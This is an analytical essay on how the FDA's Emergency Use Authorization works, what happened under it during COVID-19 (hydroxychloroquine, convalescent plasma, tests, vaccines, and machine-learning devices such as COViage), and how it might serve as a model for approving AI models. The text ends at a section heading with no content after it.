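# FDA Emergency Use Authorization as a Precedent for Flexible AI Approval

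## How Emergency Use Authorization works

Emergency Use Authorization (EUA) is temporary permission from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to use an unapproved medical product, or an approved product for an unapproved use, during a declared emergency. Section 564 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the main US statute on drugs and medical devices, gives FDA this power. FDA issued a few dozen EUAs before 2020 and hundreds during the COVID-19 pandemic. If governments required advanced AI models to be approved before release, they would probably need a similar legal way to allow a product out quickly when the usual evidence does not exist yet.

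Under the U.S. Code's *New drugs* provisions, nobody may ordinarily put a new drug into interstate commerce until FDA has approved an application for it. The application must contain full reports of the firm's investigations into safety and effectiveness, and FDA nominally has 180 days to approve it or offer the firm a hearing. The firm must supply "substantial evidence" that the drug works, meaning evidence from adequate and well-controlled investigations. In practice these are mostly clinical trials with a comparison group, often randomized and blinded, so that experts can separate the drug's effect from placebo effects, natural recovery and biased observation. FDA must also find that the drug is safe for its intended use and that its benefits outweigh its risks. Medical devices and biological products such as vaccines go through separate processes.

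FDA's default for approving a new drug used to be two trials, although the statute has allowed one trial plus confirmatory evidence since 1997. BioPharma Dive reports that more than half of the 49 new medicines of 2020 came to market on a single pivotal trial. In *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, two senior FDA officials, Prasad and Makary (2026), announced that one trial would now be the norm. FDA followed in June with draft guidance, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026). The gap between approval and an EUA is therefore narrower than it was in 2020, but approval of a new drug still generally rests on at least one well-controlled study, which an EUA does not require.

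### Why Congress made an exception

Pressure to release unproven products early predates the EUA. During the AIDS epidemic, FDA let patients who could not tolerate other drugs take an investigational drug, DDI, on a "parallel track" alongside its clinical trials. *FDA Emergency Use Authorization*, a short history from the Food and Drug Law Institute, recounts that some officials objected that patients would have less reason to join a trial if they could get the drug without one, and nobody would learn whether it worked.

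The more direct cause was military, and *Assessing COVID-19 Emergency Use Authorizations* (Parasidis, Berman and Zettler, 2021) traces it to the 1991 Gulf War. Just before the war, FDA changed its rules so that it could waive informed consent when the military gave troops investigational products against chemical and biological weapons. Some researchers later suggested that two of those products had contributed to Gulf War illness, and FDA withdrew the rule in 1999. By then the Department of Defense was running a compulsory anthrax vaccination program for all 2.5 million active and reserve service members. FDA had approved the vaccine against anthrax caught through the skin, but the military was worried about inhaled anthrax. Six service members sued in 2003, and a federal court stopped the program because the department had neither the troops' consent nor a presidential waiver. Eight days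 later FDA classified the vaccine as safe and effective regardless of the route of exposure. The court threw out that decision because FDA had not followed its own procedures.

Meanwhile, the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters of autumn 2001 had shown the need to plan for attacks on civilians. Congress enacted the first version of section 564 in November 2003, for military emergencies only. The Project BioShield Act of July 2004 extended it to domestic and public health emergencies, and provided $5.6 billion to buy vaccines and stockpile countermeasures, including vaccines that had not been fully tested. FDLI's history emphasizes fear of bioterrorism, while Parasidis and colleagues think the halted vaccination program made the matter urgent for Congress. Congress passed the military-only version during the lawsuit's first year, which suggests that lawmakers already had the Pentagon's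 problem in mind. The first use of the power, in 2005, did address that problem. FDA authorized the anthrax vaccine for inhaled anthrax, which made the court order moot and let the program resume.

FDA next used EUAs on a large scale during the H1N1 influenza pandemic of 2009, when it issued 22. According to FDLI, these covered medical equipment and expired lots of drugs that FDA had already approved. FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization* web page lists at least fifteen more from 2013 to 2018, thirteen of them for diagnostic tests for H7N9 influenza, Ebola and the coronavirus MERS. (The National Academies' workshop summary, *The Food and Drug Administration's Emergency Use Authorization* (2021), gives a total of just over 20 before COVID-19, which must be too low given these counts.) Before COVID-19, FDA had never issued an EUA for a brand-new vaccine. Much of the early record therefore concerns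 products that FDA already knew well, or tests rather than treatments, and is weak evidence of how EUAs perform with truly novel products.

Congress amended the EUA statute in 2013. Until then, the Health Secretary had to "declare an emergency," and the declaration lapsed after a year unless the Secretary renewed it. The Secretary now declares only that circumstances justify authorizations. A material threat can be enough, and the declaration no longer expires after a year. If a product has been under an EUA for more than a year, the amendments also require the government to explain to its sponsor in writing what the obstacles to approval are and what each side should do about them. A declaration can now remain in effect for many years. One issued in April 2013 for H7N9 tests was still supporting EUAs when the Secretary broadened the finding behind it in July 2024.

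### From a threat to an authorization

The process begins with a finding about the world, before anyone considers a particular product. The U.S. Code's *Authorization for medical products for use in emergencies* provides four possible grounds:

- The Secretary of Homeland Security determines that there is a domestic emergency, or a significant potential for one, involving a heightened risk of attack with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear agent.
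- The Secretary of Defense makes the equivalent determination for a military emergency. Since 2017 this ground has also covered other agents that pose an imminently life-threatening and specific risk to US forces.
- The Secretary of Health and Human Services determines that there is a public health emergency, or a significant potential for one, that involves such an agent or a disease it may have caused. The emergency must affect, or have a significant potential to affect, national security or the health and security of Americans abroad.
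- The Secretary of Homeland Security identifies a material threat sufficient to affect national security or the health and security of Americans abroad.

Natural outbreaks qualify because a virus is a biological agent. The words "significant potential" also give officials considerable discretion. In August 2025 the Health Secretary relied on them for New World screwworm, an animal parasite, so that FDA could authorize veterinary drugs before any emergency existed.

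The Health Secretary then issues the EUA declaration, a formal statement that circumstances justify authorizations. It is legally separate from the better-known declaration of a public health emergency, and neither requires the other. One EUA declaration can support many authorizations. FDA cannot authorize a product for emergency use without a declaration, but once one is in place, the agency decides which products to authorize.

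A company or government body then applies for authorization. In its main guidance on the power, *Emergency Use Authorization of Medical Products and Related Authorities* (2017), FDA asks applicants for the available evidence on safety and effectiveness, the known gaps in that evidence, manufacturing details, any approved alternatives, and draft fact sheets for clinicians and recipients. If an applicant cannot supply everything in time, FDA will review what there is, though missing data may delay or prevent authorization. Ideally, much of the work happens earlier, in "pre-EUA" exchanges that can start before any declaration exists. FDA says it can decide within hours or days when it has already seen adequate information this way, so the speed comes partly from preparation as well as from the lower standard.

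Before deciding, and as far as circumstances allow, FDA consults the Assistant Secretary for Preparedness and Response and the directors of the National Institutes of Health and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). If FDA grants the request, it issues a letter that defines the product, the authorized use and the conditions.

### What a product has to satisfy

The agent named in the declaration must be able to cause a serious or life-threatening disease or condition. This is rarely the hard part.

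An EUA differs most from approval in the evidence it requires. FDA must conclude, from the totality of the scientific evidence available, that it is reasonable to believe the product "may be effective" in diagnosing, treating or preventing the condition. FDA therefore needs only a reasonable belief that the product might work. The evidence includes data from well-controlled trials "if available." Otherwise FDA can consider laboratory results, animal studies, case reports and uncontrolled trials. The statute sets no minimum number of studies, and in its guidance FDA commits only to judging case by case, on a lower level of evidence than approval needs. Peter Marks, then head of FDA's vaccine center, defended this flexibility at the National Academies workshop by saying that the statute's drafters had in mind potentially more destructive disasters, such as chemical warfare. That is a fair reason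 for a low standard, but the same standard applies in emergencies where waiting a few months for a trial would do much less harm.

FDA must next find it reasonable to believe that the product's known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks. It can therefore count benefits that are only hoped for and harms that nobody has yet observed. The balance depends on the threat. For an EUA issued before an emergency, FDA expects that, except in the most catastrophic scenarios, only fairly mature products with safety data and advanced effectiveness testing will meet this standard.

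Finally, there must be no adequate, approved and available alternative. An approved drug is unavailable if supplies cannot meet the whole need. It may be inadequate if, for example, it comes only as a tablet and some patients cannot swallow tablets, or if the germ may be resistant to it. This criterion limits EUAs to needs that approved products don't meet, so a product can stop qualifying when a competing product is approved.

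A product that meets every criterion still has no right to an EUA, because the statute provides that the Secretary "may" authorize it. FDA can decline or give priority to other products.

| | Ordinary drug approval | EUA |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A firm's application, at any time | An EUA declaration, then a request for a particular product |
| Evidence | Substantial evidence of effectiveness, plus safety and a favorable balance of benefit and risk | Reasonable belief that the product may be effective and that known and potential benefits outweigh known and potential risks |
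| Duration | No fixed end, unless FDA withdraws approval | Until the declaration ends or FDA revokes the EUA |
| Conditions | Approved labeling, manufacturing standards and safety reporting | Fact sheets, harm reporting and records for unapproved products, and optional limits on distribution and use; FDA may waive some manufacturing and prescription rules |
| Liability | Ordinary tort law, unless a PREP Act declaration covers the product | Immunity except for willful misconduct, if a PREP Act declaration covers the product |

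Expanded access and accelerated approval resemble an EUA but are separate routes. Expanded access gives patients an investigational product outside a clinical trial, but FDA's rules for investigational products still apply, whereas use under an EUA does not legally count as a clinical investigation. Accelerated approval, unlike an EUA, is a form of approval and does not require an emergency. BioPharma Dive describes it as clearance based on one pivotal trial, with confirmatory evidence to follow.

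### Refusal, courts and liability

FDA's usual informed-consent rules do not apply to a product under an EUA. Instead, FDA must set conditions, as far as practicable, to ensure that recipients know the product has only emergency authorization, what its significant benefits and risks are, and how much about them is unknown. Recipients must also learn that they may accept or refuse the product, what happens if they refuse, and what alternatives they have. The President can waive the option to refuse for members of the armed forces in certain circumstances. Diagnostic tests are a practical exception, since a patient giving a sample may not know which test a laboratory will run. Manufacturers may also decline to supply an authorized product, because FDA cannot use section 564 to compel anyone to do so.

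Someone who thinks FDA got an authorization wrong has little recourse in court. Under the statute, actions under the section by the Health, Defense and Homeland Security Secretaries "are committed to agency discretion," which in American administrative law puts them largely beyond judicial review. This covers both the declaration and the authorization. The service members who got FDA's anthrax decision overturned on procedural grounds would have had a much harder time challenging an EUA. Limiting review makes the process faster and more legally certain, but it leaves correction mostly to FDA itself and to political pressure, which can work for or against an authorization.

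Manufacturers' explicit protection from lawsuits comes not from Section 564 but from the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness (PREP) Act of 2005, which Congress passed amid fears of avian influenza. The Act lets the Health Secretary issue a separate declaration that gives those who develop, make, test, distribute or administer a countermeasure immunity from tort claims over its use, except for willful misconduct. Supporters thought firms would not produce risky countermeasures without this immunity. Senate Democrats, quoted by FDLI, called it a "Christmas present to the drug industry," and injured people do bear more of the cost of an injury when they cannot sue anyone for it.

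Approved products can also qualify for this immunity, so it is not limited to products with weak evidence. But an unapproved product needs a recognized legal status to qualify, and an EUA provides one. According to FDA's guidance, CDC may request an EUA for an unapproved use of an approved drug, often to preserve liability protection. FDA also holds that an EUA's terms override state laws that would add requirements for the product, including rules on informed consent. A firm with an EUA may therefore be able to sell its product under one national set of rules, with immunity from most injury claims, before it has shown that the product works.

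## What the lower evidence standard produced in COVID-19

In the first thirteen months of the COVID-19 pandemic, FDA issued more than 400 EUAs, all under the same "may be effective" standard, but the evidence behind them varied widely. FDA authorized hydroxychloroquine based on laboratory work and a few small clinical reports, and the first vaccine based on a randomized trial with more than 40,000 participants. For part of spring 2020, it also let companies sell antibody tests without authorization. The pandemic record therefore mostly shows what happened when FDA chose different levels of rigor, product by product, under a permissive statute.

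### Hydroxychloroquine

Hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine are related malaria drugs, and doctors also use hydroxychloroquine for lupus and rheumatoid arthritis. On March 28, 2020, FDA authorized supplies of both drugs from the Strategic National Stockpile for patients hospitalized with COVID-19 who could not join a clinical trial. In its memo explaining why it later withdrew this EUA, FDA (2020) listed the evidence of benefit it had in March. Both drugs acted against the virus in cell cultures, apparently at concentrations that safe doses could reach. A brief report on 100 patients in China described better results with chloroquine than in an unspecified control group. In a French study, viral load fell more in 20 patients on hydroxychloroquine than in a nonrandomized comparison group. Parasidis and colleagues also mention a randomized pilot study, not on FDA's list, that found little or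 no effect in 30 patients.

President Trump had promoted the drugs nine days before the EUA. Rick Bright, who then ran the federal agency that requested the EUA, alleged in a whistleblower complaint that the administration had pushed for it relentlessly. He also said the request was meant to head off a nationwide access program that health department leaders were planning, which would have released far more of the drug. If that is right, the EUA was the more cautious of the two options.

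FDA revoked the EUA after eleven weeks, partly because the papers it had relied on compared the wrong drug concentrations. When FDA's reviewers redid the comparison, they found that the suggested doses were unlikely to affect the virus. Doses high enough to affect it would have been toxic. The reviewers found this by rereading papers that FDA already had in March, so a somewhat slower review might have caught the mistake without a new trial.

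The other main reason was better clinical data, above all from RECOVERY, a British trial that randomly assigned hospital patients to one of several treatments or to usual care. Within 28 days, 421 of 1,561 patients on hydroxychloroquine had died (27.0%), against 790 of 3,155 on usual care (25.0%). The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of death rates ran from 0.97 to 1.23, which rules out a large benefit but not some harm. Underdosing doesn't explain the result, because RECOVERY's full course was 9.2 grams, well above what the EUA suggested, according to *Efficacy and Safety of Hydroxychloroquine for Hospitalized COVID-19 Patients*, a review of the trials.

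There is less evidence for milder cases. In *The PRINCIPLE randomised controlled open label platform trial of hydroxychloroquine*, 7 of 190 outpatients on the drug were hospitalized or died, compared with 6 of 194 on usual care. Patients on the drug recovered somewhat sooner, but they knew they were taking it. The EUA had never covered outpatients.

It's hard to say how much damage the hydroxychloroquine EUA itself did. Prescriptions soared after FDA issued it, according to *Innovation Law and COVID-19* (2023), a book chapter on how US law shaped pandemic medicine. But doctors could already prescribe the drug off-label, and the president's endorsement presumably influenced them too. Revoking the EUA did not take the drug off the market, because doctors could still prescribe it off-label. Some physicians were still promoting it in December 2020.

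### Convalescent plasma

Convalescent plasma is the liquid part of blood from people who have recovered from an infection, and it contains their antibodies. In April 2020, FDA set up a nationwide expanded access program for it, run through the Mayo Clinic. More than 2,700 hospitals signed up, and over 97,000 patients had received plasma by mid-August, but the program produced almost no good evidence. Easy access drew patients away from clinical trials, as some officials had feared would happen with the AIDS drug DDI, and some trials closed because they couldn't enroll enough people.

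The main evidence for the EUA was an analysis of about 35,000 of the Mayo program's patients. Among those who received plasma within three days of diagnosis, 8.7% died within a week, compared with 11.9% of those who received it later. Every patient in the study received plasma, and the two groups may have differed in other ways, including how sick they were and how many antibodies their plasma contained, so the difference in deaths can't show that plasma saved anyone.

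Leaders of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) advised FDA to be cautious. Trump called the delay a "deep state" plot against his reelection. FDA issued the EUA days later, on August 23, the eve of the Republican National Convention. Parasidis and colleagues note that no new evidence of effectiveness had emerged in the meantime.

At the announcement, FDA Commissioner Stephen Hahn claimed that plasma would save 35 out of every 100 people sick with COVID-19. He confused a relative reduction in deaths with an absolute one. In the Mayo figures above, the death rate was about 27% lower in relative terms, but the absolute difference was only 3.2 deaths per 100 patients, even if plasma had caused all of it. Hahn retracted the claim the next day.

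The RECOVERY trial mostly settled whether convalescent plasma worked against COVID-19. *Convalescent plasma in patients admitted to hospital with COVID-19*, the trial's report in *The Lancet*, found that 1,399 of 5,795 patients given plasma died within 28 days, as did 1,408 of 5,763 on usual care. Both rates were 24%, and the ratio between them was 1.00, with a confidence interval of 0.93 to 1.07. Severe allergic reactions were rare but more common with plasma, affecting 16 patients against 2 on usual care. A smaller trial published in January 2021 found a benefit when patients received plasma very early in the infection, and FDA narrowed the EUA the following month. In March, NIH stopped its own trial in emergency departments because plasma did not significantly benefit patients with mild or moderate symptoms.

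British researchers found out whether plasma worked by randomizing 11,558 patients. American hospitals had treated about eight times as many by mid-August without finding out. Most of this opportunity to learn was lost before the EUA, during expanded access. The EUA made the problem worse, because investigators had difficulty enrolling patients in two randomized trials that NIH funded a month later with nearly $50 million. But any legal route that gives patients wide access outside a trial would have had much the same effect.

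Two other treatments show that acting on thin evidence doesn't always end badly. For the antiviral remdesivir, FDA had early results from a randomized trial of 1,063 hospital patients, whose median recovery took 11 days on the drug and 15 on placebo. The difference in deaths was not statistically significant. The trial's sponsor then offered remdesivir to the placebo group, which made it harder to learn whether the drug saved lives. A larger World Health Organization trial later suggested that it had little or no effect on deaths. Monoclonal antibodies, laboratory-made versions of human antibodies, turned out better. Experts called the data behind the first EUAs in November 2020 "sparse," but in a later trial of 769 high-risk patients, a two-antibody combination from Eli Lilly cut hospitalizations and deaths by 87%.

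### Tests: too strict, then too lax

FDA's first COVID-19 EUA, on February 4, 2020, was for a test that CDC had developed in ten days. CDC sent kits to fifty state and local health laboratories, and no more than eight could get them to work properly. The problem was in the kits' negative controls, the samples that should show no virus. CDC did not tell states that they could resume testing until the end of February.

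Other laboratories might have filled the gap. Before the emergency, FDA generally let hospital and university laboratories use tests they had developed themselves. Once the emergency powers were in force, it expected them to obtain EUAs, so they faced stricter requirements than in normal times. Companies making test kits also spent weeks working with FDA while the virus spread largely undetected. FDA even required laboratories to send positive results from the CDC test back to CDC for confirmation. A lower evidence standard doesn't help much if every product still has to wait for an individual review.

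FDA then overcorrected. On March 16 it announced that it would not object if companies sold antibody tests before any FDA review, provided that they had validated the tests themselves, notified the agency and disclosed that FDA had not reviewed them. (Antibody tests look for signs of past infection, whereas the CDC test looked for the virus itself.) FDA was choosing not to enforce its usual requirements, not issuing an EUA, and it had made no finding that any of these tests met even the "may be effective" standard.

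Many poor antibody tests reached the market. Jeffrey Shuren, then head of FDA's device center, acknowledged this at the National Academies workshop in 2021 and said some officials had been promoting antibody tests at the time as a way to reopen the economy. On May 4, 2020, FDA told commercial manufacturers to apply for EUAs within ten business days. It also set minimum performance levels, under which a test should detect antibodies in at least 90% of people who have them and return a negative result for at least 95% of people who don't.

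Even a test that meets those levels can mislead when few people have had the disease. Suppose 50 people in a group of 1,000 have antibodies. The test will find 45 of them, but it will give false positives for about 48 of the other 950. More than half of the people who test positive have no antibodies, though they may now believe they are immune.

On April 28, FDA issued an "umbrella" EUA for antibody tests that had passed independent validation, then revoked it in July. Parasidis and colleagues partly blame the umbrella EUA for the influx of tests. The March policy seems the more likely cause, since it came six weeks earlier and required no independent validation.

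Shuren concluded that tests should not enter the market "sight unseen." He pointed to South Korea, which validated tests in a similar way but had arranged much more in advance. It had lined up developers, stockpiled supplies and guaranteed purchases, and it could evaluate tests centrally. Its emergency authorization process was open for only one month.

### Vaccines: a higher bar inside the same law

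FDA could legally have authorized a vaccine on early laboratory and clinical data, but it decided in advance not to. In June 2020 guidance, it said that a vaccine should prevent at least 50% of cases in a placebo-controlled trial, with the lower end of the confidence interval above 30%. In October it added guidance specifically on EUAs, which called for a median of at least two months of follow-up after the final dose. FDA also took the applications to public meetings of its outside vaccine advisers.

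The two-month rule made an authorization before the November 3 election very unlikely. The White House objected that there was "no clinical or medical reason" for the guidance and tried to block it. FDA published much of the same advice in briefing papers for an advisory meeting, and the White House relented on October 6. Trump called the guidance a "political hit job."

Pfizer and BioNTech's trial enrolled about 43,500 people aged 16 and over. Researchers randomly assigned half of them to get two doses of vaccine, three weeks apart, and the other half to get placebo injections. Starting a week after the second dose, they counted 8 confirmed cases of COVID-19 with symptoms in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group. Because the groups were about the same size, efficacy was roughly 1 − 8/162, or 95% (with an interval from about 90% to 98%), which was far above FDA's minimum.

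The trial still left important questions open. Its main outcome included mild disease, and critics had complained beforehand that a vaccine could meet the trial's goal without preventing hospitalizations or deaths. The researchers didn't routinely test people without symptoms, so they could not tell from the results whether the vaccine stopped transmission. Only 153 participants were 16 or 17. A trial of this size can also miss rare side effects. On the first day of Britain's vaccination campaign, for example, two health workers with a history of allergies had severe reactions.

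FDA's advisers voted 17 to 4 for authorization on December 10. The next morning, the White House reportedly told Hahn to authorize the vaccine that day or resign, and FDA issued the EUA that evening. The agency denied that pressure had affected its review. The pressure probably changed the timing by hours or days at most, since the evidence and the advisers' vote were already public. FDA authorized Moderna's vaccine a week later, on similarly strong results. It fully approved the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine for people aged 16 and over on August 23, 2021, a little over eight months after the EUA.

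The higher standard seems to have caused little delay. Pfizer announced its first efficacy results on November 9 and applied for authorization on November 20, once it had enough follow-up. Most of the speed had other causes. Researchers had worked on the underlying mRNA technology for years, FDA let companies combine trial phases, and by September the government had spent more than $10 billion, partly on orders for 800 million doses of vaccines that might not have worked. *Innovation Law and COVID-19* also credits FDA's clear standards, because companies knew in advance what they had to show.

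### Weighing delay against error

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the choice between releasing a drug early and waiting for trial results. A new drug could go to 10,000 hospital patients a month, and a trial will show in three months whether it works. The drug prevents 2 deaths per 100 patients treated if it works, and its side effects cause 1 death per 200 if it doesn't. The table gives the lives saved or lost by releasing the drug early rather than waiting for the trial. The last column shows how likely the drug must be to work for early release to save lives on average.

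| Policy | If the drug works | If it fails | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone now; trial still finishes in 3 months | 600 saved | 150 lost | 20% |
| Release to everyone now; trial takes 12 months because few people enroll | 600 saved | 600 lost | 50% |
| Release now, but only through a trial that gives it to half of patients | 300 saved | 75 lost | 20% |

In the first row, early release looks attractive even for a drug that will probably fail, which is roughly the reasoning behind the "may be effective" standard. The second row is closer to what happened with plasma. Early access slows the trial, so if the drug is useless, patients keep receiving it for longer. Early release is therefore worthwhile only if the drug has at least a 50% chance of working. Releasing the drug only through a trial, as RECOVERY did with several treatments, is better than the early release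 in the second row unless the drug has more than about a 64% chance of working.

The example leaves out some harms of losing the trial, such as better drugs going untested because doctors think they already have a treatment. It also assumes that patients can be randomized, which won't always be practical. And vaccines go to healthy people, often hundreds of millions of them, so even a small risk can cause a lot of harm if the vaccine fails.

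Vaccines had an evidence problem too. In October 2020, Marion Gruber, who ran FDA's vaccine research office, worried that an EUA might interfere with ongoing trials, and suggested expanded access as an alternative. After FDA issued the EUAs, Pfizer and Moderna supported telling placebo recipients what they had received and offering them the vaccine. It was ethically hard to deny them the vaccine, but offering it ended the clean comparison that researchers needed to study long-term effects. The loss mattered less than it did with plasma, because the trials had already answered the main question.

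### Defenders, critics and public trust

At the National Academies workshop, FDA's center directors largely defended the agency's record. Patrizia Cavazzoni, who headed the drug center, said that when FDA authorized hydroxychloroquine, hospital patients were dying and no treatment was expected soon. She added that the EUA was narrow and that FDA revoked it when the data changed. Peter Marks, of the vaccine center, conceded some errors but thought science had corrected them, and wanted "minor redecoration not renovation" of the EUA system. Emer Cooke, head of the European Medicines Agency, said that emergency and conditional authorizations had worked better for vaccines than for treatments, mainly because the vaccine trials were better.

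Parasidis and colleagues are more critical, at least about treatments. They argue that FDA favored current patients over future ones, and that it failed to attach conditions to the remdesivir and plasma EUAs that would have protected ongoing research. They want stronger trials before authorization and mandatory data reviews afterward. But they consider the vaccines largely a success, and credit this partly to FDA's decision to demand more than the statute required.

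The critics have the better argument on plasma. By August 2020, FDA had known for months that trials were struggling to recruit, and it could no longer offer the excuse that it was acting in the first weeks of a crisis. The hydroxychloroquine decision is easier to defend, because FDA limited the drug to patients who couldn't join a trial and reversed the decision fairly quickly. But being able to reverse a decision only helps if someone is running the trial that would reveal the mistake. FDA had RECOVERY's results by June largely because British hospitals had organized the trial.

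The effects on public trust are harder to measure. In an August 2020 poll, 78% of Americans, including more than 70% of both Democrats and Republicans, thought that politics rather than science was driving the vaccine approval process. The next month, seven former FDA commissioners warned publicly that the administration was undermining the agency's credibility. In Gallup's polling, the share of Americans willing to take an FDA-authorized vaccine rose from 50% in September to 58% in November, and acceptance was still growing in March 2021. FDA's stricter guidance and public meetings may have helped, but so may the vaccines' visible success. We can't tell from these polls how much each contributed, or how much of the earlier distrust came from the weak EUAs and how much from the president's open fight with the agency.

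## How authorizations are supervised and ended, including those for AI devices

FDA can correct a bad EUA only if it finds out that the product is failing. With hydroxychloroquine, it found out largely from a British trial. The agency also supervises products itself by attaching conditions to each EUA, and it can later revise or revoke the EUA. During the pandemic it used these powers on several machine-learning devices. For the device examined most closely below, FDA used its conditions much more to control how the company sold and changed the product than to find out whether it worked.

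Besides the standard conditions, such as fact sheets and reports of harm, FDA may require a company to collect and analyze data on safety and effectiveness while the EUA lasts. If FDA doesn't, the company can meet every condition of its EUA without learning anything more about whether its product works.

### COViage: a locked algorithm

On September 24, 2020, FDA authorized COViage, software from the San Francisco company Dascena that predicts which hospital patients with COVID-19 will get much worse. The authorization letter describes two predictions (FDA, 2020). One is for "hemodynamic instability," meaning that the patient will need drugs to support the heart or blood pressure at some point during the stay. The other is for "respiratory decompensation," meaning that the patient will need a mechanical ventilator.

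COViage takes seven items from the hospital's electronic records: age, gender, heart rate, temperature, breathing rate and the two blood pressure readings. Once a patient's record has a value for each, two algorithms calculate the risks. Both use gradient-boosted trees, a machine-learning method that combines the results of many small decision trees. If a risk exceeds a preset threshold, the hospital's report lists the patient as "High Risk." The software calculates the risks only once per hospital stay. Doctors can't change the threshold or ask for a new calculation, even if the patient's condition changes substantially within days.

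FDA based its decision on Dascena's validation of COViage using past records of adults with COVID-19 who entered three hospitals between March 1 and June 3, 2020. FDA's letter includes neither the number of patients nor any measure of accuracy, so readers can't tell from it how many deteriorating patients COViage would miss or how many false alarms it would raise. FDA also didn't cite any evidence that patients did better when their doctors saw the predictions. It reasoned that early warnings would probably improve care and help hospitals ration scarce intensive care beds. That reasoning is plausible and was probably enough for a "may be effective" finding, but it is much weaker evidence than a trial would provide.

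The validation data could also go out of date. Doctors decide when to use a ventilator, so COViage predicts their decisions as well as how sick the patient will become. On June 16, less than two weeks after the data ended, researchers running the RECOVERY trial announced that the steroid dexamethasone reduced deaths among patients on oxygen or ventilators. Hospitals soon adopted it widely. An unchanged algorithm that did well on patients from the spring might therefore have done worse on patients in the winter.

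FDA required Dascena to supply instructions and separate fact sheets for clinicians and patients, and to distribute COViage only to facilities with trained staff. The company's advertising had to state that FDA had neither cleared nor approved the product, and could not suggest that it was safe or effective for the authorized use. FDA also told clinicians not to rely on COViage alone, and warned that a patient without a high-risk result might still deteriorate.

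Dascena needed FDA's authorization to change any of the EUA's terms. The letter defined the product by its two algorithms, their inputs and their preset thresholds, so the company would presumably have needed permission to retrain a model or change a threshold. FDA's general policy is a little more flexible. In *FAQs on Emergency Use Authorizations (EUAs) for Medical Devices Related to COVID-19*, the agency says it can agree to some changes under an existing EUA, while others may need a new one.

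This rule protects hospitals from untested updates, but it also slows repairs when an algorithm becomes less accurate. FDA kept the right to check each change to COViage, but it excused Dascena from following the agency's quality system rules for the product. For software, those rules normally govern how a company designs and tests its product and controls changes to it.

Both Dascena and the hospitals had to report adverse events. These reports can work well when a drug causes an allergic reaction, but they're poorly suited to catching a wrong prediction. If COViage rates a patient as not high risk and the patient ends up on a ventilator, staff will probably blame COVID-19 rather than the software. To find the fault, somebody would have to compare predictions with outcomes across many patients. FDA required hospitals to keep records of use, but it didn't require that comparison.

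### Three other machine-learning devices

CLEWICU, which FDA authorized on May 26, 2020, is the device most similar to COViage. It also predicts respiratory failure and hemodynamic instability, but in intensive care units. FDA first authorized ELEFT, a tool from the company Eko, the same month. ELEFT analyzes an electrocardiogram for signs that the left ventricle is pumping out an unusually small share of its blood, a possible complication of COVID-19.

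The Tiger Tech COVID Plus Monitor, authorized on March 19, 2021, is an armband with light sensors that record blood flow for a few minutes. A machine-learning model then looks for patterns that may accompany infection, such as signs of abnormal clotting. FDA meant the armband for people who had already passed a temperature check, not as a diagnostic test.

When FDA announced the Tiger Tech EUA, it reported a hospital study of 467 people without symptoms, 69 of whom had confirmed infections. The armband flagged 98.6% of the infected people and correctly cleared 94.5% of the others. About 15% of the people in the study were infected, but in a school of 1,000 where only 1% are infected, the same accuracy would produce around 54 false alarms for 10 real infections. This estimate assumes the model works as well on schoolchildren as on people in a hospital.

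### Revision and revocation

FDA can revise or revoke an EUA if the product no longer meets the statutory criteria, or if the change is needed to protect public health or safety. In February 2021, for example, it narrowed the EUA for convalescent plasma. FDA notes in *Authorization of Emergency Use of Certain Medical Devices During COVID–19; Availability* (2026) that when it revokes an EUA, it must publish the decision and its reasons.

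Most revocations get far less attention than the one for hydroxychloroquine. The federal notice index frtracker.app lists four notices from March 2025 to January 2026 that together revoked seven EUAs for diagnostic tests. Companies often request revocation because they have stopped selling a test or have obtained ordinary clearance for it, so the number of revocations is a poor measure of how many products failed.

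On August 27, 2025, FDA revoked the EUAs for the Pfizer-BioNTech, Moderna and Novavax vaccines. It published the formal notice, *Revocation of Emergency Use of Three Biological Products; Availability* (2025), on October 2. The vaccines stayed on the market under ordinary approvals, but for fewer people. According to RAPS (2025), a professional society for regulatory specialists, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said the approvals covered people at higher risk, starting at six months of age for Moderna, five years for Pfizer and 12 years for Novavax. Pfizer's EUA had covered younger children, so children under five lost access to that vaccine.

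Kennedy presented the decisions as fulfilling four promises, one of which was to end the COVID-19 emergency. FDA had revoked the hydroxychloroquine EUA because new evidence undermined it. In the vaccine case, the government's policy had also changed, and FDA could use the same power to carry out that change. After FDA revoked the three EUAs, the EUA declaration for drugs and biological products remained in force as the legal basis for other treatments that still depended on it.

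### Why COVID-19 EUAs lasted so long

The general public health emergency for COVID-19 ended on May 11, 2023, but the EUAs did not end with it, because the EUA declarations were legally separate and had no expiry date. The Health Department had also prepared for the change by amending its underlying finding on March 15, 2023, to include a "significant potential" for a public health emergency, according to an FDA presentation. FDA could then keep existing EUAs in force and issue new ones without anyone having to claim that the emergency was ongoing.

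Keeping the authorizations in place made practical sense because hospitals and households were still using authorized tests and treatments, and an abrupt end would have made many of them unlawful to sell. But an EUA with no end date weakens a company's incentive to seek ordinary approval. Although FDA encouraged device makers to apply for it, many companies could keep selling without doing so.

The Health Department finally set end dates in 2026. On June 29, Kennedy determined that circumstances no longer justified the COVID-19 declarations:

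| Products | When the EUA declaration ends | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic tests, respirators and other medical devices (three declarations) | December 26, 2026 | 180 days |
| Drugs and biological products | June 29, 2027 | 12 months |

When a declaration ends, all remaining EUAs issued under it end the same day. As of early December 2026, the device EUAs therefore have about three weeks left. By the time they end, tests will have been eligible for COVID-19 EUAs for almost seven years.

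The department said it was ending the authorizations because approved COVID-19 treatments were now broadly available, according to *HHS Sets Timeline to End COVID-19 Emergency Use Authorizations* (2026), a post on Big Molecule Watch, a law firm's blog. That reason would have supported ending at least some authorizations earlier, since FDA had approved remdesivir in 2020 and the antiviral Paxlovid in May 2023. Kennedy said the decision would reassure the public that emergency powers are "temporary and targeted," according to Respiratory Therapy. The statute did little to guarantee that, because it left the timing largely to the Health Secretary.

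### From emergency use to ordinary clearance

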